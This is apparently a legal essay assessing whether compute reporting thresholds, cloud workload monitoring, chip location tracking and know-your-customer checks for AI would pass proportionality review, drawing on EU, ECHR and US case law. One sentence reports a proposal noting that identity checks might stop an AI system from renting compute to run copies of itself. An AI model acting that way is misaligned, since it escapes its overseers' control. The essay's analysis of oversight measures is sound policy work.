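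Francisco Urbina makes the more basic objection that two things can be compared by quantity only if they share some property, and he thinks rights and public goals often share none. For example, being very big doesn't make a house pretty. According to *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, a review of Urbina's 2017 book, he would replace proportionality with narrowly defined rights that the government may never limit.

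Applied to AI, this might mean an absolute right to publish model weights unless they give substantial help to someone making a weapon of mass destruction. Judges could apply this rule without weighing anything, but its drafters would have to do much the same weighing earlier, when they decided how much help was substantial and why this danger justified an exception but a wave of computer fraud did not. The rule could still be an improvement, since developers would know it in advance and frightened judges would have less room to stretch it. Mathews (2021) finds Urbina's case against proportionality unconvincing, but is not a neutral reviewer, having written with Stone Sweet about the test's worldwide spread.

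Alexy answers the general objection by arguing that judges compare how much a magazine's money and an officer's honour each matter under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. The constitution provides the common measure. This is only a partial answer, because two judges can agree on that measure and still read the constitution quite differently.

Easy cases are a better reply. Germany made tobacco companies print health warnings on their packets, and almost anyone can see that this was a small burden compared with the harm of smoking. Urbina replies that this is an intuition, which doesn't prove that anyone has measured anything. The philosopher Ruth Chang's work suggests extending the argument by starting with the easy case and making the burden slightly heavier at each step, with a larger warning, then a plain packet, then a limit on sales. It would be strange if one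 small step made the burden and the harm impossible to compare.

The steps do lead to cases in which neither side seems weightier. Alexy would call these ties, but a slight change to one side would break an ordinary tie and may not break these. Suppose a judge cannot decide between a ban on publishing model weights and the danger it addresses. If the government then exempts one more university laboratory, the ban becomes slightly milder, but the judge will probably still be undecided. Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher, thinks words like "more important" are too vague to settle some cases. The practical result may be the same, since on either view a court has a reason to leave the choice to the legislature.

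Kai Möller defends balancing without measurement. In *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, a reply to Urbina, Möller explains that striking a balance between privacy and security means making a moral argument about how much of each to protect. Alexy also accepts that moral argument is indispensable. Alexy's numbers stand for statements such as "this interference with free expression is serious", which someone still has to justify.

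If so, the formula cannot settle a dispute over AI, but the parties can use it to identify what they disagree about. A developer and a regulator might agree that a ban is a serious interference and that the feared attack would do serious harm, but disagree about the evidence. They could then run a trial to see how much the model helps novices. If they disagree about whether the ban is a serious interference, no experiment will help, and somebody needs the authority to decide. Pirker (2013), in *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review*, complains that scholars pay too little attention to this institutional side of balancing. Judges are reasonably well placed to check whether a government's evidence is as reliable as the government says, but they have a weaker claim to decide how much freedom a society should give up for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

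## Is monitoring of computing power proportionate?

Compute monitoring covers measures that reveal quite different things. A government can require developers to report their largest training runs, cloud providers to record what customers do with rented chips, or exporters to ensure that chips transmit their location. A court could uphold one of these measures and strike down another.

| Design | What it collects | Who sees it | How long it lasts | Law in early December 2026 |
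|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report training runs | The size of a run and facts about the model | The regulator, and sometimes the public | Ten years for some EU documentation | In force in the EU and California |
| Cloud providers record workloads | How much compute a customer uses, and probably for what kind of task | The provider, and the regulator on request | A law would have to set a limit | Not required by the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 |
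| Chips report their location | Signal delays that show roughly where a chip is | The exporter and the U.S. Department of Commerce | Checks continue after the sale | Before Congress |

### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations. A developer outside the EU needs a representative who keeps the technical documentation for ten years after release. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

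President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first American threshold in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. California's SB 53 now sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that New York's RAISE Act is similar.

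Cloud monitoring has less legal backing. The revoked order would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. In November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chip servers worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

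The Chip Security Act would create the third kind of monitoring. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to make companies track the location of advanced chips they send overseas, or monitor their inventories. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed it.

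### Does training compute track danger?

Few judges would object to the aim of detecting dangerous models early. But a computing-power threshold helps only if models above it are more likely to be dangerous than those below it.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, argues that compute thresholds are proportionate. As developers use more compute, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly. Its practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. The language model GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until its training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when it improved sharply. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of how people score the tests. A regulator can also estimate compute before training starts and check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies.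 The article recommends using the threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

The training-compute threshold has become a less reliable filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It belonged to a new family of models that reason at length before answering and do better on many tasks when given more time. Their ability therefore depends partly on inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

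Developers once spent about 99% of a model's training compute on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. These stages can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold further. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that they are worth a doubling of the training budget about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, there would be four doublings, and a developer could match a 10^25-operation model with

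10^25 / 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations

That is far below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the biggest developers keep using more compute, so models that are no longer remarkable also exceed it. A threshold that nobody updates will eventually miss some dangerous models and include many ordinary ones.

This evidence is about general ability, and a model that is good at coding is not necessarily good at helping a poisoner. Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

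A reporting duty would probably still pass the suitability test, which is easy to meet. The models trained with the most computing power are still among the most likely to have new abilities, and a report alerts the regulator to them. But a government could not rely on the same measure to decide which models are safe enough to leave alone, because low computing power does not show that a model is safe.

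Monitoring inference as well as training would give regulators a better picture of what models can do, but it would create a problem at the next stage of the proportionality analysis. Monitoring would extend from a small number of training runs to the everyday operation of chatbots that millions of people use.

### When may a fixed line misfire?

At the necessity stage, a developer could argue that a fixed threshold for training compute is crude. The developer may have trained a very large model that only translates weather reports, and the regulator could have examined the model instead of counting the operations used to train it.

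The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar argument in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). British law bans political advertising on television and radio. An animal-rights group wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates, but the broadcasters' clearance body refused to clear it because the group's aims were political. The group was not the kind of rich interest that Parliament feared would buy influence over public debate, and it argued that the law should have exempted campaigners like itself.

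The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It held that a state may adopt a general rule even if it produces hard individual cases, and that the stronger the general justification, the less weight one hard case carries. Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban carefully. Wealthy interests could have exploited a looser rule by setting up front groups to campaign for them, and case-by-case decisions would have brought uncertainty, expense and accusations of bias. The group could still use newspapers, the internet and other media.

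Much of this reasoning fits a compute threshold. Developers can usually tell in advance whether they will cross it, whereas they might argue for months about whether a model is "dangerous". The AI Act is also less strict than the British ban because it lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. Still, the judges were almost evenly divided, and they relied heavily on Parliament's thorough review, so a threshold set without explanation would get less protection.

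*Animal Defenders* also concerns only rules that cover too much. It doesn't apply to a developer's complaint that the threshold misses equally dangerous small models, which is a question of suitability.

Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count the compute they use to generate artificial training data, and whether they should count compute twice when a run fails and they restart it. The AI Act counts the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial data, but this leaves open how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Companies have a reason to choose whichever method keeps them just under the threshold, so regulators may have to audit them, which would make a simple reporting requirement more burdensome.

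Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model-based trigger and regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute. That might suit the purpose better, since a company's budget doesn't shrink when it discovers a more efficient algorithm. It would spare a small company that trained one large model, but would cover everything a big company does, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets. Because this changes the burdens without clearly lightening them, it may not count as a less restrictive alternative. SB 53 partly combines the two approaches by reserving its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

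If companies only have to file a short report, balancing should not be difficult. A company that spends many millions on a training run can afford to report the run's size. The greater burden is the risk of a leak, because competitors would like to know when a rival is training a new model and how big it is. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. Without that requirement, the interference with the company's business would be considerably more serious.

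### Compelled disclosure and California's test case

In the United States, a developer would be more likely to argue that a reporting law forces it to speak. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent, and the outcome of such a case can depend on which standard the court applies.

Courts usually start with strict scrutiny when a law dictates what somebody must say. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, a rule on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The more lenient *Zauderer* test lets the government require disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The condition on burden is closer to balancing than anything in the usual American tiers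 of scrutiny.

California's AB 2013 is an early test for AI. It requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026 and asked for an order blocking it, which Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. The judge reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped people compare models on the market, but declined to apply *Zauderer*, which arose from misleading advertising, and used *Central Hudson* instead. Bernal found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where the case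 was still pending in June 2026.

In earlier decisions, the Ninth Circuit has favoured requirements to disclose facts over requirements to give opinions. In 2019 it let a city require shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. In 2024 it blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. But the court can treat even scientific facts as controversial, and it has rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

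A company's statement that it used 3 × 10^26 operations is almost purely factual. A published assessment of the probability that its model will cause a catastrophe is much more like the reports the Ninth Circuit has blocked. The case over California's AB 2013 is therefore a greater concern for the risk assessments that a compute threshold triggers than for reporting the number of operations.

A confidential report to the regulator is less burdensome than publication, so it would fare better under the proportionality test. In the case about children's services, however, the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment may apply even to reports that stay confidential. Bernal treated the California summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products, which a confidential report cannot do. A developer could therefore argue that the milder duty should face a stricter standard.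 That would be an odd result, and the government could answer that companies routinely file confidential tax and safety reports. The xAI appeal may not resolve the point, since it concerns a law that requires publication.

### Recording workloads in the cloud

A reporting duty depends on the developer's honesty. Cloud providers could check these reports, because many developers rent chips from them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that providers keep records of heavy use, verify what customers are doing and, if necessary, cut off their access.

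Providers already have billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is running. Heim and colleagues conclude that this is probably enough to work out how much compute a customer used and whether it was training a model or running one. Providers would need to see the customer's code and data to confirm what data it trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test.

The aim is the same as for developer reports, and the suitability argument is stronger in one respect because a second company can contradict a false report. The design has two large gaps. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so they would be checking themselves. Customers might also disguise a training run or move it to a country with no such rule. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that making the classification hard to evade still needs research and that the scheme depends on international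 adoption. A court would probably accept a partial check as suitable, but the gaps would reduce the benefit it could count at the balancing stage.

Whether monitoring is necessary depends on whose records the provider keeps. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the data-retention directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* because it covered practically everyone. Several governments kept similar national laws, and France required communications companies to store every user's traffic and location data for a year. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that EU law forbids such general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, even serious crime.

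The court allowed exceptions that a legislator could use. A state may order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, provided that a court or independent body can review the order. A state may also order targeted retention against serious crime if it selects people or places by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The court was more permissive about records that only identify a customer.

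A compute-use threshold is an objective criterion of this kind. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes nearly everyone who rents a server. A law that made providers record every customer's workloads, in case one proved dangerous, would be much closer to the French scheme. The government could invoke the national-security exception only temporarily and in response to a real threat, so a general worry about what AI might one day do would be a weak basis for permanent records on everyone.

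The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to accept bulk collection. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the British intelligence agencies' interception of international communications, which Edward Snowden had revealed. The court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to discover threats it doesn't yet know about. It divided the process into steps:

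1. The agency intercepts communications and briefly stores them.
2. Computers search them using selectors, such as an email address.
3. Analysts read what the search has picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them.

The interference with privacy grows at each step, so the state needs what the court called "end-to-end safeguards". The United Kingdom lost because a government minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception, warrant applications did not specify the categories of selectors, and searches linked to a particular person did not need prior internal approval.

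The same steps are a good guide for cloud monitoring. A program that counts a customer's operations and deletes the count if it stays low would interfere very little with the customer's rights. If the count is high, an official could ask the customer to explain it. Opening the customer's code or data would be much more intrusive, and the law should require an independent body to approve it first. A scheme that normally stopped at counting would have a good chance of passing the balancing stage, but one that gave officials open access to customers' files would probably fail.

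### How much privacy does a company have?

These rulings protected people whose phone calls and messages can reveal their friendships, illnesses and political views, whereas a training log mostly records how a company uses its chips. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of farmers who received EU subsidies, the Court of Justice held that a company can rely on the Charter's data-protection rights only if its official name identifies a person. The Court struck down the publication rules for individuals and upheld them for companies.

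The European Court of Human Rights treats companies' offices and correspondence as covered by Article 8 of the Convention, but allows the state more room to interfere with companies than with individuals. In *Bernh Larsen Holding and Others v. Norway* (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared, whether or not it was relevant to their taxes. The court accepted this, partly because the measure was aimed at companies and partly because Norwegian law contained safeguards against abuse.

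American law also protects business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An AI law could avoid this defect by letting providers challenge an inspection before they have to comply.

The data-retention rulings therefore apply only weakly to a report about a corporate training run, but they apply fully to records about people. A provider collects personal data when it records an individual researcher's work or the conversations passing through a chatbot, even if the regulator is interested only in the company running the chatbot. Drafters can avoid most of the problem by requiring providers to collect totals rather than content.

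### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act has a narrower purpose than the other designs. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Protecting national security is a legitimate aim, but knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether someone is using it to train a dangerous model.

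The toughest option in the bill is a ping. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and usually much closer, because signals travel more slowly through cables than light does in a vacuum. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since a busy network could have caused the delay. The method also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key and used it to answer from somewhere else.

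Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had worked with two colleagues to compare the methods. They found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The researchers expect location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling costlier, but they say nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

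Some of the bill's options are weaker. It would allow "periodic" inspections, and Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Inventory monitoring, which the bill would also permit, failed CSET's security criterion. A court applying the proportionality test would probably still find the law suitable as a whole, but it would have reason to ask why companies should bear the cost of a check that is easy to evade.

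Chipmakers have disputed whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, though the company put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that at the end of November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software. The software uses signal delays, among other data, and covers more than 100,000 chips. This makes it harder to call tracking infeasible, but opponents could also cite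 Nvidia's voluntary scheme as a milder alternative if it turns out to work as well as a law.

The intrusion on privacy seems small. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the cloud proposal, told Reuters that pings would show only the country a chip is in, roughly speaking. These chips sit in data centres, so their location, unlike a phone's, doesn't reveal where anyone sleeps or worships. The intrusion would be greater if a law also covered graphics cards in home computers.

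Security is the more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that tracking features could give hackers a new way in, and cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with a built-in route for government access. A researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, which does not stop a company from adding one.

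Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence, verified before they could connect. This would go beyond monitoring chips to controlling their use. If the licensing system failed or an official misused it, a hospital or laboratory could lose its computers. At the balancing stage, a court would have to give that risk much more weight than the burden of recording which country a chip is in.

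The four questions would rarely arise in a challenge to the American bill. Its location checks regulate exported hardware and don't obviously burden speech, so an American court might apply rational-basis review. A data-centre owner in Malaysia could not invoke the EU Charter against the US government. All four questions would arise if the EU or one of its member states adopted a similar law.

### The easiest design to defend

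Developer reporting is the easiest of the three to defend, as long as the report is short and confidential. It affects a few companies that can afford it and requires almost no personal data. It also gives the government far fewer chances to observe other people's activity than cloud monitoring does. Chip location may intrude even less on privacy, but it mainly targets smuggling and adds hardware or software that someone might attack.

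The main weakness of developer reporting is that compute is becoming a worse measure of danger. A legislature can reduce this problem by making the regulator review the threshold regularly, publish its reasons and add models that tests show to be dangerous. Dishonest reports are harder to deal with. Records from cloud providers, limited to very large workloads, would help, and a government could justify them more easily if it first tried developer reporting and found that companies were hiding training runs.

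This defence justifies little beyond the reporting requirement. If a developer also needed permission to start any training run above 10^25 operations, the same imperfect threshold would determine whether it could do its research at all. A court should then demand much better evidence that the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

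## Are know-your-customer rules proportionate?

A report on a training run gives the regulator the number of computing operations used, and a know-your-customer rule adds the name of whoever paid for them. A cloud provider can check identities before renting out a large amount of compute, and a developer can check them before giving a user access to a model's riskier abilities. Keeping criminals and hostile armies from getting either is a legitimate aim, so the difficulties begin at the second stage of the proportionality analysis. The two checks affect very different groups, since few customers can pay for a frontier training run but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot.

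### Checks before renting compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes detailed rules for cloud providers. The scheme would start with customers who use about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers would monitor billing records, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the know-your-customer check would lose access.

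The check resembles what a bank does for a corporate account. Besides providing its own documents, the customer would have to identify its beneficial owners, the people who really control a company or own at least a quarter of it. Egan and Heim also suggest that if an AI system tried to rent computers to run copies of itself, a provider that insisted on dealing with a real legal entity might stop it.

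In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a rule of its own. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces it to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin set out the details, which differ from Egan and Heim's scheme at nearly every step:

| Step | Egan and Heim's scheme | The U.S. proposal |
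|---|---|---|
| Who must pass a check | Customers at or above a very high compute threshold | Foreign customers of U.S. cloud companies and their resellers |
| What the provider checks | Company papers, directors, purpose; owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers | Customers' and owners' names and addresses, payment details, and internet addresses with the date and time of access |
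| What it stores | Records of access granted or denied | Records of each check, for two years |
| What it reports | Customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, such as unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern | Foreign customers' training of large models that someone could use for cyberattacks |
| Whom it refuses | Unverified customers, and blacklisted companies without a licence | Unverified customers, and any person or country that the Commerce Department bars |

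The Department of Commerce took comments on its proposed know-your-customer rule until 29 April 2024, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the rule from March 2025.

Export controls cover some of the same ground, but their status is unclear. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era control on advanced chips, and would not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that once the rule was formally rescinded, no U.S. export control would restrict renting cloud compute. A year later the law firm Pillsbury advised that the unenforced rule was still legally in effect. The department has since made new rules on remote access to chip servers.

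Kharon reported that the department also warned in May 2025 that cloud services for models from companies headquartered in China may need a licence if the provider has "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. When a duty depends on knowledge, a provider can benefit from not asking. This is a good reason to make providers identify their largest customers, even if the rest of the 2024 proposal is not adopted.

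### Checks before using risky capabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, so the company offered vetted access instead of releasing the model to the public.

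About 50 organisations initially took part in Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity AI programme. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic invited another 150 organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the newcomers came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, telecoms and healthcare organisations. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

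After partners pass the check, classifiers still monitor their use for signs of misuse but don't block their requests, according to an online summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, also called *Project Glasswing*. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, with less blocking than ordinary users face (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI also has a programme for cyber defenders.

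These are still private choices. If a law required them, judges would have to decide what to compare them with. A government defending the law would argue that vetted access is milder than a total ban on the model, because some people can still use it. An excluded researcher would argue that, compared with an open release, it excludes nearly everyone. The researcher's comparison is the better starting point, since a restriction has to be justified against the freedom people would have without it.

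### Evidence from banking

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and both sides can cite their record. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply.

Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers evaded the rule by splitting large sums across several days or accounts. This is called structuring, and Congress later made it a crime. Others hid behind shell companies, which exist only on paper. Compliance with rules on financial crime cost an estimated $40.7 billion for American institutions in 2022 and $274.1 billion for institutions worldwide.

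These figures show that banks file reports when regulators punish them for not doing so, and that customers adapt, but not how much money laundering the checks prevented. A court would need to know that at the balancing stage. A government that cited banking as proof that identity checks stop criminals would overstate this evidence.

Banks also turn away legitimate customers. Some have closed the accounts of charities working in war zones and of small money-transfer firms, because vetting them cost more than they brought in. Bankers call this de-risking. A cloud provider would have the same incentive if regulators could fine it for accepting a dangerous customer but nobody could penalise it for refusing a harmless one.

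Structuring, or splitting activity to stay below a threshold, is probably harder with compute than with cash. A launderer can split $50,000 into six deposits with little loss, but splitting a training run among six cloud providers makes it much less efficient, because the chips work best in one large cluster with fast connections. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so few could avoid it by making a project slightly smaller. To catch developers who split a run, they suggest that providers compare customer lists by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both lists.

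This advantage shrinks as developers learn to build capable models with less compute. Egan and Heim accept that a threshold low enough to catch small but dangerous models would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. A government could therefore show that checks on large customers help against large projects, but it could not use the same evidence to justify checks on everyone who rents a server.

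### SIM cards in Germany

Since 2004, German phone companies have had to record the name, address and date of birth of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card, although they don't need this information for billing. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, who campaigned against state surveillance, argued that the law treated every phone user as a suspect. They also said that it did not work, because criminals could give false names or use stolen or foreign cards, and that nobody had shown registration reduced crime.

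In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's SIM-card registration law by six votes to one. It held that registration makes investigations faster and simpler, and that a law can be useful even if people can evade it. A court that took this view would not reject identity checks on cloud customers merely because some will use shell companies to evade them.

The phone companies' records did not show whom people called, when, or from where, so the court considered the interference "rather limited", though not trivial. The companies had to delete the data at the end of the year after the contract ended. German law also required two legal provisions, one allowing the company to release the data and another allowing the particular authority to request it. Germany's constitutional court calls this a double door. Independent data-protection officials supervised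 the requests.

Egan and Heim's scheme collects more about each person than the German law did, including nationality and an official ID number. But it would collect this only for the owners and managers of a few very large customers, and it does not require access to the customers' code or data. A European version would have a good chance of surviving proportionality review if it had a fixed date for deletion and separate legal bases for disclosing the data and for obtaining it (the "double door").

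If a European country copied the U.S. proposal, it would be harder to justify as proportionate than the German register. The proposal would have providers record the internet addresses from which a customer connects, with the date and time of each connection. Those logs are close to traffic data, and the German register was acceptable because it contained none. The drafters could remove most of the problem by dropping the logs.

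*Breyer* would give less support to a law that made everyone show a passport before using a chatbot. Judge Carlo Ranzoni, who dissented, objected that a name and phone number make it possible to link a person to sensitive communications. The majority could answer that the register contained no communications. A chatbot company, however, may hold both the user's name and months of conversations about illness, debts or politics, so Ranzoni's objection would be much stronger against a passport requirement.

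The court also declined to decide whether freedom of expression includes a right to communicate anonymously, so a chatbot user could still argue that it does. Breyer, in *No right to anonymous communications?*, called the ruling a black day for whistleblowers, press informants and people in need of advice.

### Ownership registers in Luxembourg

EU rules against money laundering also require companies to disclose their beneficial owners to a national register. In 2018 the EU opened these registers to the general public. A Luxembourg company and the owner of another asked for public access to their entries to be restricted, and their case, *WM and Sovim*, reached the EU's Court of Justice.

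The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), a press release on the ruling, explains that public access to the register passed two stages of the proportionality test and failed the others. Fighting money laundering was important enough to justify a serious interference with privacy, and openness could help. But public access let anyone in the world look up a person's finances, keep the information and pass it on. The previous rules had given access to authorities and to people who could show a legitimate interest. The judges found that the extra benefit of opening the register to everyone did not make up for the extra intrusion.

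The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the judges replied that this did not justify opening the register to everyone. *CJEU rules on invalidity of rule allowing public access to BO Register* notes that they were also not persuaded by the legislature's statements that public access "can contribute" to fighting abuse and "would also help" investigations, since a helpful measure is not always strictly necessary. Luxembourg later limited its register to national authorities, professionals with duties under the money-laundering rules and people with a legitimate interest, according to Mondaq.

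Under the ruling, companies could still identify their owners to the authorities. For AI, the ruling is most directly relevant to who may see identity records. A regulator could probably receive the names of people behind a very large training run, but a public list of everyone with access to a model's hacking abilities would be hard to defend. Publishing such a list would also be unwise, because attackers would learn whose accounts to steal.

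The reply to the Commission may matter more. A government might say that it must check every user because it cannot precisely define a risky use of AI. By the reasoning in that reply, difficulty in drafting a narrower rule would not justify the broader intrusion. The government could cite *Animal Defenders*, which concerned Britain's broad advertising ban, but Parliament had carefully examined the alternatives in that case, which is a much stronger defence than saying that a line is hard to draw.

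### Age checks in Texas

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites by six votes to three. Adults have a right to see much of what those sites publish, but the majority held that they have no right to avoid proving their age. It reasoned that states may keep the material from children and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. The majority considered the burden on adults only "incidental", so it applied intermediate scrutiny.

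The website owners warned that people would stay away for fear of exposure. The majority answered that the sites and the firms that check ages for them have "every incentive" to assure users of their privacy. That is optimistic, because a company that tries to protect its database can still be hacked. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, pointed out that some adults will give up lawful speech to avoid being identified. She would have asked whether Texas could protect children equally well while interfering less with adults, and she thought the law might pass even that test.

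A law that required identity checks for AI would not automatically get the same treatment. The majority's reasoning depended on children having no right to the material. An adult who asks a chatbot how viruses spread is asking for information that any adult may lawfully read. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that sexual content is so far the only kind of speech for which the court has allowed different limits for adults and minors. In 2011 the court applied strict scrutiny to a California law on violent video games and struck it down.

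*Paxton* can be read more broadly to mean that any law aimed at unprotected speech gets intermediate scrutiny if it burdens protected speech only incidentally. A government could then argue that its AI law targeted help with crimes. The Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled how courts should identify a law's main target. A check limited to requests for working attack code would fit this argument far better than one required of every user.

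Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers are easier to defend in the United States because renting chips is mainly conduct rather than speech. A court might apply rational-basis review or, if it found an incidental burden on speech, the intermediate scrutiny used in *Paxton*.

### Would a milder check do?

The most obvious way to narrow a cloud rule is to raise the compute threshold. A government that wants to know who is training frontier models doesn't need to identify a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. The U.S. proposal is vulnerable on this point because it covers foreign customers of every size. It also reaches further than its wording suggests, because a provider has to find out which customers are American before it can exempt them.

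The proposal itself contains a milder alternative. Providers could apply for an exemption if they ran an approved programme that looked for warning signs, such as suspicious account activity or complaints from the police, and verified only the customers it flagged. A challenger would ask why this was enough for some providers but not all. The government could reply that only well-equipped companies can run such a programme reliably, but it would need evidence for that.

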